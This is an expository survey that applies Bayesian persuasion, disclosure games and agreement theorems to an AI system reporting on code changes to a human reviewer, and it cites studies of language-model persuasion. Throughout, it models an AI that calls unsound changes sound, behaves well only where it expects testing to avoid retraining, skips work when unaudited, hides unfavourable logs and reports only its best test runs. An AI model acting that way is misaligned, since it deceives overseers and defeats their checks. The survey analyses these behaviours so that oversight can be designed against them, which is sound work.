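The reviewer gains nothing in this example partly because the AI system moves first. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the sender's advantage of knowing the state from its advantage of proposing first. The receiver can always ignore the messages, so the paper compares Bayesian persuasion to an ultimatum, in which one side makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse.

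Suppose the reviewer instead commits, before the system chooses its rule, to approve only if her posterior is at least 0.9. The system's best rule is now to lie about 1 in 21 unsound changes. It wins approval for a third of all changes, and her score rises from 0.7 to about 0.97. She has to keep to her standard, though, and a report that left her posterior at 0.6 would tempt her to approve. Software that enforces a fixed merging policy could hold her to it. Lin and colleagues expect receivers who know the sender's payoffs to bargain over the rule if nothing guarantees the sender the first move.

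### Whether training commits an AI system

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several settings in which commitment is a reasonable approximation. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers register trials before they enrol patients. Kamenica's example of school grades is closer to a deployed AI system. A school may know every student's ability before it decides how to grade, but it can still be treated as committed if its grading policy is public and covers many students.

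A trained AI system resembles the school in some ways. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually stay fixed between updates, and the same network may report on thousands of changes. Testers can run it on changes they know to be sound or unsound and count how often it calls an unsound one "sound". Training could produce the 3-in-7 rule without any plan to persuade. If the system is rewarded for approvals, and reviewers keep adjusting to the error rate they measure, following that rule earns the most reward. If reviewers adjust slowly, training will probably favour more lying than the rule involves.

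But a network with fixed weights can still work out in each case which report best serves its objective, and a system that does so is playing cheap talk, not following a fixed disclosure rule. Lin and colleagues break commitment into three parts: the sender decides on a rule before the game, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then follows it. Testing can replace the honest announcement only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose it falsely calls 1 in 21 unsound changes "sound" in tests but calls every change "sound" in use. A reviewer who relies on the test results thinks each report has a 0.9 probability of being true, so she approves every change and scores 0.3, whereas she would have scored 0.7 by ignoring the reports.

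An AI system that knows its developers can retrain it may want to avoid modification, and AISI asks how this would change a debate between AI systems. The effect could help or hinder commitment. If developers retrain any system that they catch lying about more than 1 in 21 unsound changes, a system that wants to keep its present aims has a reason to stay below that rate. In effect, the developers have committed first. But the same wish also gives the system a reason to behave well only where it expects someone to measure it. Much depends on whether it can tell tests from real use. If it cannot, it has to follow one rule in both, which is close to what the theory means by commitment. For the cases in between, AISI mentions modelling the system as a player with imperfect recall that cannot be sure whether it is in a test or in real use.

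Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official rule produces the message with some probability, and otherwise the sender says whatever it likes. The receiver cannot tell which has happened. Suppose the AI system's announced rule governs 80% of its reports, and in the other 20% it always says "sound". The system can compensate by announcing a rule that lies about only 2 in 7 unsound changes. Its overall rate of lying is then 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7, so it still wins approval for 60% of changes. If the rule governs less than 4/7 of reports, no rule can make "sound" credible, and approvals drop to zero. In this example, a small loss of commitment therefore doesn't reduce the system's influence. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) connect such robustness more generally to the sender having a unique equilibrium payoff.

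Frechette (2017) presented a laboratory version of partial commitment. The sender chooses a rule for what to say about the colour of a ball, and the receiver sees this rule. The sender then learns the colour and may secretly revise the rule. The original rule applies with a known probability, and by raising that probability the experimenter can move the game gradually from cheap talk to Bayesian persuasion. The design would also suit language models, because it measures how a sender departs from an announced rule when free to do so.

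### Many decisions and one adviser

AISI also asks how sensitive Bayesian persuasion is to its assumptions, for example when the state has several dimensions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a case where the state is a string of *n* bits. An AI system sees the string and commits to a rule for what to reveal about it. The human then guesses every bit. She scores 1 for each correct guess, while the AI system scores 1 for each bit she guesses to be 1. The code review example has a single bit, where 1 means "sound", and a longer string represents a batch of changes.

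Let *R*₀ be the human's average score if she guesses from the prior alone, and *R*max her best average score under any rule that is optimal for the AI system. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

*R*max ≤ (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

Since *R*₀ is at least *n*/2, *R*max is at most 3/2 times *R*₀. For ten changes that are each sound with probability 0.3, *R*₀ is 7, and advice from a system with these aims can raise her score to at most 8.5.

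The proof uses the fact that whenever the human guesses 1 for a bit that is really 0, the system gains a point and she loses one. A rule that earns the system many points therefore limits how many she can earn. One rule always available to the system is to draw a second string at random from the prior and reveal that the truth is one of the two strings, without saying which. Each bit is then either certain or equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the human, who breaks ties in the system's favour, guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1. The system's optimal rule must earn it at least as many points as this one, which gives the bound.

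If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing, because the system can treat each bit as it treats the single code change. If they are nearly independent, the gain is small. Suppose each string's probability is at least (1 − η) times what it would be if the bits were independent and each kept its own probability of being 1. The human's gain is then at most η*n*, and the ratio of *R*max to *R*₀ is at most 1 + 2η. With ten changes and η = 0.05, the system's reports give the human at most half an extra correct decision.

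Dependence between bits helps the human because a message that makes one bit look better may reveal others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which only six strings are possible. From the prior alone, the human gets 3.1 bits right on average. The system's optimal rule earns it 5 points and raises her score to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. After one of its messages, she knows the string is either 100101 or 100110, so she gets the first four bits right and guesses 1 for both of the last two, which benefits the system. The best possible constant therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, but nobody has determined its exact value.

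These results limit how much a human can learn from such an adviser, but they do not guarantee that she will learn anything. A receiver who updates by Bayes' rule, knows the sender's rule and has the right prior cannot do worse on average than by ignoring the message. If she is wrong about the sender's rule or the prior, she may do worse. The ceiling also applies only when the AI system picks the rule. In the example of the single code change, the reviewer can gain nothing under the ceiling, but she reaches 0.97 by committing first to a standard of 0.9. Competing advisers might also raise her score above the ceiling, which Yachbes and Tardos leave to future work.

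### The human as the one who persuades

In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose reversing the roles, so that the human is the sender and the AI system is the receiver, which has its own payoffs and chooses the action. Both start from the same prior. The human designs information that makes the action she wants the best one for the system too. They then repeat the process, using each posterior as the next prior. Zhang and colleagues see this as a way to steer AI systems where direct control is impractical.

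The human needs to know something that the AI system does not, and this could plausibly be where she will check its work. Kamenica describes a model by Lazear in which police decide how predictable to make their speed traps, and the same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose overseers can audit one in five of an AI system's tasks. The system gains 1 by taking a shortcut on a task but loses 2 if that task is audited, so it works properly only if the chance of an audit is at least one half. If the audits are secret and random, it takes shortcuts on every task. If the overseers announce exactly which tasks they will audit, it works properly on those 20%. Their best policy is to name 40% of the tasks and audit a random half of them. The system then works properly on all the named tasks, which is twice as many with the same number of audits.

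The shared prior matters a great deal here. If the system knows how the overseers select the named tasks but believes they audit only one task in ten overall, it will put the chance of an audit on a named task at about 0.31 and take shortcuts everywhere. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion without a shared prior. In one of their examples, a politician designs a policy experiment to make a bureaucrat work harder. She can gain from it only if their priors differ. A human sender who misjudges the AI system's prior may therefore choose the wrong disclosure policy.

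Persuasion also does not change the AI system's aims. If a shortcut raised the system's payoff by 3 and an audit lowered it by only 2, the system would take the shortcut even when certain of an audit, so no information about audits would help. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that modeling an AI system's beliefs accurately is difficult, as is designing signals when the environment is only partly observable. They expect the repeated exchange to stabilize but do not prove that it will. The proposal looks most promising for narrow uses such as audit schedules, where overseers control the secret information, can publish their policy and can automate the random draw.

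### Language models as persuaders and receivers

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models argue for 475 disputed claims. The receiver, a small language model called Llama-3.1-8B, gave its position on a seven-point scale before and after. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader, moved it by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three, while GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62. The receiver mattered as much as the persuader, since DeepSeek-R1 moved another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points in a single round.

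Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it for persuading the receiver. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 against the receiver used in training. Against Mistral-7B, which was not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to a new receiver.

The experiment may not measure Bayesian persuasion. During training the sender saw the state before it wrote, and the receiver saw a message but no rule, which is closer to cheap talk. The shifts are also suspiciously large. If a Bayesian receiver rounded its probability to one of seven evenly spaced points, a sender could exploit the rounding to raise the average report, but by at most one point. Shifts of 1.27 and 1.48 therefore suggest that the receivers were not updating by Bayes' rule, or that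 their priors did not fit the evidence. Cheng and You note that language models are not perfectly rational receivers. Their study is best read as a test of persuasive skill inspired by Bayesian persuasion.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, came closer to the theory by imposing commitment. They copied the parts of the sender's prompt that shape its messages into the receiver's prompt, so that the receiver knew the rule. An algorithm then searched for better prompts for both sides. One test case was the prosecutor and judge, with the same prior of 0.3. They report that the method reproduces the theory's results in such classic problems. The language models had been through alignment training and struggled to hide or blur information, so Li and colleagues added a second model that graded how well each message concealed the truth and had the sender revise it.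 Because the messages were optimised in this way, the result is little evidence of what language models would do unprompted. It suggests that ordinary alignment training left these models more forthcoming than the optimal persuader, much as the senders tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues revealed more than the cheap-talk equilibrium allows.

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader instead explains its disclosure rule during the conversation, without having committed to it beforehand. This is easier to use in practice, but the persuader can give a false explanation as easily as a true one. When an AI system claims to flag four in seven unsound changes, the reviewer has reason to believe it only if she can check the claim against the system's record.

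Researchers have also used language models to compute solutions or to play the ideal receiver. Before using models to find equilibria, Lin and colleagues tested several on textbook problems with known answers, and only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to update by Bayes' rule and always choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Since most of the models Lin and colleagues tested failed, such an instruction probably does not guarantee the behaviour it describes.

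Real messages also contain wording that carries no evidence about the state. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models this wording as framing, which may shift the receiver's belief in a way that Bayes' rule does not justify. A small shift is enough to remove the reviewer's protection. Suppose a confident description of the AI system raises her starting belief from 0.3 to 0.4, although still only 30% of changes are sound. The system can now call two in three unsound changes "sound", and she will believe that a change with that label has exactly a one-half chance of being sound. She approves about 77% of changes and scores 0.53, below the 0.7 she would get by rejecting everything.

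## Evidence that can be withheld but not faked, and the price of checking

The AI system in the code review could call any change "sound" because nobody could check the claim. Suppose it can instead attach a test log, recorded by separate software, that it cannot edit. Such a log is *verifiable evidence*, meaning evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot fake. A machine-checked proof that the code is correct would also qualify, but the system's own explanation of why its code works would not.

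If a log settles whether a change is sound, a system with a sound change will attach it. A system with an unsound change has nothing helpful to attach, so the reviewer rejects any change that arrives without a log. She scores 1 instead of 0.7, even though the system still benefits from approval whether or not the change is sound.

### Why silence counts as bad news

The same reasoning works when there are many grades of quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven apples he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

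Suppose an AI system makes a change whose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The log records this number, and the system's payoff is the reviewer's estimate of it. If every system stayed silent, her estimate would be 0.5, and any system with quality above 0.5 would gain by showing its log. The systems still silent would then have an average quality of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show their logs too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a system with quality 0 has no reason to show its log.

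Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of it but cannot misreport it. In every equilibrium he considers, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision, because the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable. Milgrom excludes equilibria in which the buyer ignores all reports, since a buyer who sees precise and relevant data does better by using it. There is no similar reason to exclude babbling equilibria in cheap-talk models.

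### Where the argument breaks down

Unraveling requires the reviewer to know that the system has a log. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect only the share price. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the sender in Dye's model may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none.

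Suppose the AI system has a log with probability 3/4. Let *x* be the reviewer's estimate after silence, so systems with logs above *x* show them. The silent systems are the quarter without logs, which average 0.5, and those with logs below *x*, which average *x*/2. The estimate must therefore satisfy

*x* = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75*x* × *x*/2) / (0.25 + 0.75*x*),

which gives *x* = 1/3. A third of the systems that have logs hide them, and the reviewer overrates nearly all of these systems. She also underrates those that really have no log. Even if 99% of systems have a log, the threshold is 1/11, so about 9% of those with logs still hide them. A small doubt about whether evidence exists therefore protects a much larger amount of concealment.

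Tests that sometimes give no clear result also make it possible to hide bad results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows his product is bad says nothing, and buyers cannot tell him from a seller whose test was inconclusive. Overseers can prevent this by recording every run automatically, because they then know a log exists and can assume the worst if it is missing.

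Evidence may also cost something to produce or show. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that costs prevent unraveling only if they outweigh the benefit of disclosing. If an approval is worth 1 to the AI system and a proof costs it 0.2, sound changes will still come with proofs. In the example with graded quality, though, a cost of 0.1 keeps the lowest fifth of systems silent, because a system at 0.2 that stays silent is judged at the silent average of 0.1, so proving its quality gains it only 0.1.

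Voluntary disclosure can also fail when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from, such as approve or reject. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of log, which indicate that a change is sound with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2. If no system shows its log, the average is 0.57 and the reviewer approves everything, so even the system with the best log has no reason to show it. The reviewer is then right with probability 0.57, compared with 0.77 if she saw every log. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies such games in general and finds that voluntary disclosure may leave many low states mixed with high ones, greatly reducing the receiver's payoff. The example also has a second equilibrium, in which the reviewer rejects any change without a log and the systems with the two better logs show them. A rule that no change may be merged without its log would select that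 equilibrium.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. Suppose an AI system runs ten tests whose scores are pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and shows only the best, which will average about 91. A reader who knows there were ten tests can infer that the other nine scores average about half that, but a reader who thinks there was only one test will be badly misled. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) analyses senders who gather information privately before they communicate. If an AI system can run tests privately, its overseers would need a record of the attempts as well as the results.

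The direction of the sender's bias also matters. The reviewer reads silence as weakness because she knows the system wants to look good. That inference does not hold for a capable system that would rather fail a test on purpose.

When no evidence about quality is available in advance, a seller can still offer a warranty against something buyers can observe later, such as a breakdown. Grossman finds that sellers of every quality offer a full warranty, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of a bad product. Buyers then no longer need to know the quality. A loose equivalent in the code review would be to deduct more than 1 from the AI system's payoff whenever an approved change later fails. The system would then be worse off if an unsound change were approved and later failed, provided that the failure is discovered while the deduction can still affect the system.

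### When the power to disclose does harm

Unraveling helps the reviewer because she is the one reading the evidence. If an opponent also reads it, the same process can hurt the party the AI system is trying to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI system that shares her goals observes her type and can either publish proof of it or stay silent. The attacker then chooses what to do. The table shows what each side gets.

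| Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff if strong | Defender's payoff if weak | Attacker's payoff if she is strong | Attacker's payoff if she is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without the AI system, the attacker knows only that the defender's two types are equally likely. His average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack, so he makes a minor attack. The defender then gets 2, whatever her type.

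With the AI system present, she would still get 2 if it stayed silent in both cases. But when she is strong, the system can raise her payoff to 3 by publishing the proof, since the attacker then stays away. Because the system always publishes when she is strong, the attacker can conclude from silence that she is weak. He then launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, although the system makes the best choice for her in each case.

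The system could prevent this by committing to silence before it learns her type. A non-binding promise would not be credible, because the system would want to break it whenever she turned out to be strong.

Dye's model suggests another remedy. Suppose the AI system can prove the defender's type only half the time and the attacker knows this. If the system is silent, he believes she is strong with probability 1/3. A major attack then earns him 1.33 on average and a minor one 1.67, so he makes a minor attack. The defender gets 3 when the system can prove her strength and 2 otherwise, or 2.25 on average. She does better with such a system than with none, as long as it has proof no more than two thirds of the time. Above that, silence is strong enough evidence of weakness that the attacker goes back to major attacks.

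Keeping the advice private does not always help either. In a second example from the same paper, the AI system speaks only to the defender, but her payoff still falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker expects her to be well informed and changes his plan. Neither game is zero-sum, and both use payoffs chosen to produce the effect, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is. They are most relevant to public security reports, because a developer that publishes proof of every system it has secured also reveals to attackers which ones it has not.

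### Checking one claim out of two

Evidence takes time to examine, so a reviewer may have to choose which part to check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a listener who decides whether to accept a speaker's request, which is justified or not depending on two aspects of the case. The speaker knows both aspects, but the listener can check at most one. She commits to a rule that specifies what the speaker may say, which aspect she will then check and when she will accept. The best rule maximizes her chance of deciding correctly, given that the speaker will say whatever is most likely to get the request accepted.

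Suppose a code change has two scores, one for correctness and one for security, and each can be 0, 1 or 2. All nine combinations are equally likely, and the change deserves approval if the scores add up to at least 2. Only (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) total less than 2.

If the reviewer always checks correctness, her best policy is to approve if it scores 1 or 2 and reject if it scores 0. She is then wrong in two of the nine cases, (1,0) and (0,2). She does better if she lets the AI system name the aspect to check and approves only if that aspect scores 2. The system will name an aspect that scores 2 whenever there is one, so her only mistake is to reject (1,1), one case in nine.

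No rule can do better than this. Some report gives a (1,1) change its best chance of approval, and the same report can accompany a (1,0) change. The (1,0) change will then be approved whenever (1,1) would be approved after a check of correctness, since both score 1 on correctness. Likewise, a (0,1) change with that report will be approved whenever (1,1) would be approved after a check of security. The chances of wrongly approving these two changes therefore add up to at least the chance of rightly approving (1,1). Once the chance of wrongly rejecting (1,1) is included, the chances of a mistake in the three cases sum to at least 1, which means at least one error in nine on average.

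Glazer and Rubinstein showed that finding the best rule is equivalent to solving a linear program. The program minimises the total probability of mistakes, subject to linear inequalities that come from trios of cases like the one above.

The reviewer does not have to commit to the example's rule in advance. A score of 2 is enough to justify approval, and if the named aspect scores lower, rejection is right in three of the four remaining cases. The reviewer does need to know that the system looked at both aspects before naming one. In a related model in *Selected Facts*, the sender sometimes reveals a weaker fact than she could in the equilibrium that is best for her, so the receiver must allow for understatement.

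### A check that costs 0.1

Now suppose the reviewer has no log but can check for certain whether a change is sound, which reduces her payoff by 0.1. A check always leads to the right decision, so her payoff is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Without a check, her expected payoff is her posterior probability that the change is sound if she approves, and one minus that probability if she rejects. She therefore prefers to check whenever her posterior is between 0.1 and 0.9.

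Suppose also that the AI system commits to a rule for its reports, as in Bayesian persuasion. Its old rule was to call all sound changes and 3 in 7 unsound ones "sound", which left her at 0.5. She would now check every change with that label and approve only the sound ones, so approvals would fall from 60% to 30%. To win approval without a check, a "sound" report has to leave her at 0.9 or above. If the system makes such reports with probability *r* and otherwise reports "unsound" truthfully, her posteriors average to the prior when

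0.9*r* = 0.3, so *r* = 1/3.

The system then calls every sound change "sound", along with 1 in 21 unsound ones. The string construction shows that it cannot do better. Its payoff as a function of her belief is 0 below 0.1, equal to the belief itself between 0.1 and 0.9 (she checks, and approves if the change is sound), and 1 from 0.9 upwards. A string stretched over this graph rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.9. At a belief of 0.3 its height is 1/3, which is the highest payoff the system can get.

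The reviewer rejects two thirds of the changes and is right about all of them. She approves the remaining third and is right about 90% of those, so she scores 2/3 + 0.3, or about 0.97. She never carries out a check. She could get the same outcome by committing to approve only at 0.9 or higher, but she doesn't need that commitment here, because after a weaker report she would rather check than approve.

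| Cost of a check | Approvals | Unsound changes reported as "sound" | Reviewer's score | Her score with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 1 in 231 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 1 in 21 | 0.967 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 42.9% | 9 in 49 | 0.871 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 or more | 60% | 3 in 7 | 0.700 | 0.70 |

For audit budgets, this means the number of checks is a poor measure of what the ability to check is worth. A manager who sees that the reviewer made no checks all year might cut her tools and staff until a check costs 0.5. The reviewer would then wrongly approve 30% of changes, up from 3%. Spending on cheaper checks can be worthwhile even if nobody uses them, since halving the cost from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the wrong approvals.

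An overseer should not conclude that the checks themselves are unnecessary, because that part of the result depends on the AI system's commitment. A system that chooses each report after seeing the change would call everything "sound" if it expected no checks. Suppose that when a check exposes a false "sound", the system loses *d* as well as the approval. There is then an equilibrium in which it still lies about 1 in 21 unsound changes, and the reviewer checks a random share *k* of the changes it calls "sound". The system is willing to lie only sometimes if lying gains it nothing on average:

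(1 − *k*) × 1 = *k* × *d*, so *k* = 1/(1 + *d*).

With no penalty, she must check every "sound" report. With a penalty equal to the value of an approval, she checks half of them, and with a penalty nine times as large, she checks a tenth. Her average score is 0.97 in each case, because at a posterior of 0.9 checking and approving are equally good for her. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the number of checks without making her decisions more accurate. When the game repeats, whether she checks also depends on what earlier checks taught her about the system.

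All these figures assume that a check reveals the truth. If an AI system can write faults too subtle for the reviewer to find, a reliable check takes more effort. Interactive proofs are one proposal for reducing that effort.

### Language models with a limited number of checks

Most real exchanges mix claims that the receiver can check with claims that it cannot. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle this mix. The sender sees a hidden profile of 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. In the game's three versions, the profile describes a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car. Tools can check half of the attributes, though some tools are unreliable. The sender states values for any number of attributes and adds a short written statement. The receiver can use between 2 and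 8 checks, depending on the version, and then estimates the whole profile. Each value stated lowers the sender's payoff, and each check lowers the receiver's.

The sender benefits from accurate estimates of some attributes and from high estimates of others. If a fully reliable tool contradicts one of its claims, it loses everything it would have gained from persuasion. Both sides know these rules. Five language models played both roles against one another, with 90 games for each pairing at each profile size.

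Deductions for checking explain most of the differences in payoff between receivers. In the games with 12 attributes, all five models scored between 0.83 and 0.86 for accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.83, but its checks reduced its average payoff by 1.03, to −0.20. GPT-5-mini was equally accurate, but its checks reduced its payoff by only 0.28, to 0.56. GPT-4.1-mini would have done better by making no checks at all, provided its accuracy stayed above zero.

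As a sender, GPT-4.1-mini told no measurable lies and earned an average of 0.46 across the two game sizes. The best sender, Grok-4.1-Fast, misstated both checkable and uncheckable attributes and earned 0.52, so dishonesty was associated with only a modest advantage. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers and vice versa. This pattern comes mainly from two of the five models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5-mini did well in both roles, and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both.

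To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers reran one pairing, with Grok-4.1-Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. Under cheap talk, where the sender could claim anything and the receiver had no tools, the sender lied much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped lying but left out unfavourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under these disclosure rules and least accurate under cheap talk, as the theory suggests.

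Unraveling also requires the receiver to treat an omission as bad news, but the language models did little of this. In the games with 24 attributes, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini on average estimated omitted attributes at almost exactly their prior means. This was not necessarily a mistake, because each claim reduced the sender's payoff, which could be a reason to omit even a favourable fact. An overseer who relies on a language model to screen reports should still test whether it treats missing information as bad news.

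Mahmud and colleagues also improved the Grok receiver by adding advice to its prompt, based on the tournament's most successful receivers, about which claims to check and how much to spend. In the larger games, the receiver's checking costs fell by 18.7% and its average payoff rose by 6.5%. But they tested the new receiver on messages that senders had written for the old one. In the costly-check game above, a sender that expects fewer checks lies more, so the gain might shrink once senders adapt.

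The experiment also provides little evidence about how often language models deceive without being asked, because the prompt told senders that they must persuade to maximise their payoff. Most of the five models were small or fast versions, and stronger models may be better at choosing what to hide and what to check.

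## Exchanging opinions until they agree

In the code review, the AI system knows whether a change is sound and the reviewer has only her prior. More often, each side knows something the other doesn't. For instance, the AI system may have read every log, while the reviewer has talked to the users. Suppose both want the right answer, and each honestly tells the other how likely it thinks the change is to be sound. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain premises, they cannot fully know each other's opinions and still disagree.

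### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that if two parties start from the same prior, reason by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for some event, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each party knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the parties have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

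In the proof, a party's information cell is the set of states consistent with its evidence. If the posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of states *S* that both parties know to contain the truth, and throughout *S* the first party's posterior is *p* and the second party's is *q*. *S* consists of whole cells of the first party. The event has probability *p* given each of these cells, so its probability given *S*, which is an average over the cells, is also *p*. *S* also consists of whole cells of the second party, so the same probability equals *q*, and therefore *p* = *q*.

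### A bug in one of nine commits

The theorem describes the end of a conversation but not how the parties reach it. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) has the parties take turns announcing their posteriors, and shows that they agree after finitely many announcements if there are finitely many states.

Their example has nine equally likely states, which can stand for nine commits (saved changes to a program), one of which introduced a bug. Commits 3 and 4 changed the payment code, and the question is whether either of them introduced the bug. The AI system has logs that narrow the search to one of three groups: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. The reviewer has user complaints that narrow it to {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Each knows which groups the other's evidence can tell apart, but not which group the other has found. The bug is in commit 1, so the AI system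 has narrowed the search to {1,2,3} and the reviewer has narrowed it to {1,2,3,4}.

| Speaker | Commits the speaker thinks possible | Announcement | What the announcement rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because with those logs it would have said 0 |
| Reviewer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, because with those two left she would have said 0 |
| AI system | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4, because a system with the logs for {4,5,6} would now be sure of 4 and say 1 |
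| Reviewer | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing more |

The system announces the same number twice, but only the second announcement changes the reviewer's estimate, because she learns from it that her answer of 1/2 did not change the system's estimate.

All of this depends on the reviewer knowing what the logs could have shown. Aaronson (2005) points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that messages are useless between parties who don't know which states each other's evidence can tell apart. A reviewer rarely knows this much about a language model's evidence.

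In this example, the two would have reached the same answer by sharing their evidence, since only commits 1, 2 and 3 fit both the logs and the complaints. But parties can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose a program works if and only if two files use the same data format, and each file independently uses one of two formats with equal probability. The AI system has read one file and the reviewer the other. Each puts the chance that the program works at 1/2, so they agree immediately, although they could have determined whether it works by sharing what they read.

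### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson began with the conjecture that honest, rational people might fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. He proved the opposite. If two parties with a common prior keep announcing their estimates of a number between 0 and 1, then after at most

1/(δε²) messages

their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To come within 1/4 with probability 3/4 takes at most 64 messages, and to come within 0.1 with probability 0.9 takes at most 1,000. The limit does not depend on how much either party knows.

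The proof is based on the average square of the estimates. Suppose the AI system announces *p*, and the reviewer combines this with her own evidence to reach *q*. Her estimate *q* may be higher or lower than *p*, but its average over everything she might know is *p*. The average of *q*² therefore exceeds the average of *p*² by the average of (*q* − *p*)². As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is more than δε². The same holds when she announces *q* and the system responds. Since the average square cannot exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps.

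Instead of announcing exact estimates, the parties can say only whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation so far. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), though Aaronson's proof gives a much larger constant. Sharing evidence can be faster than exchanging estimates. In one case Aaronson constructs, repeated estimates take almost 1/ε² messages, while two messages are enough if each party sends a few pieces of its evidence and adds random noise to the later ones.

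The proof also implies that if Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies with 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Real conversations plainly don't work this way. Aaronson notes that people do not usually enter arguments expecting to convince or be convinced.

Computing the estimates is harder than exchanging them. Aaronson describes a way for parties with limited computing power to imitate perfect Bayesians, using random samples and slightly noisy messages. Its running time does not depend on how much the parties know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that it is impractical.

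### Many parties and many objectives

Developers would like an AI system to agree with people about many things at once. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi 2026, first released in 2025) extends Aaronson's analysis to this case. In its model, *N* agents, at least one of them human, exchange opinions about *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. For each objective, a function scores each of *D* possible states from 0 to 1. A state might be a prompt together with the system's response. The agents may start with different priors. They have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

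Nayebi proves limits in both directions, which hold up to constant factors. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

| Result | Applies to | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Any method, in the worst case | *MN*² log(1/ε) bits |
| Stronger lower bound | Methods in which each bit shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents first establish a common prior | *MN*²[*D*ν + log(1/ε)] bits |
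| Upper bound | Agents with unlimited computing power | *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

Aaronson had already shown that two agents may need about log(1/ε) bits to agree on a single number to within ε. Nayebi's first bound multiplies this by the number of objectives and, roughly, by the number of pairs of agents, so ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as many bits. Greater precision raises the bound more slowly, since halving ε adds only a fixed number of bits for each objective and pair.

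Growth in proportion to *M* is harmless for a short list of objectives, but it becomes a problem if *M* is enormous. Thirty yes-or-no features can describe about a billion states, and if people's values included a separate judgement for each state, *M* would be about a billion too. Nayebi concludes that nobody can efficiently align an AI system with "all human values", and that developers should instead look for a small set of objectives that people can agree on.

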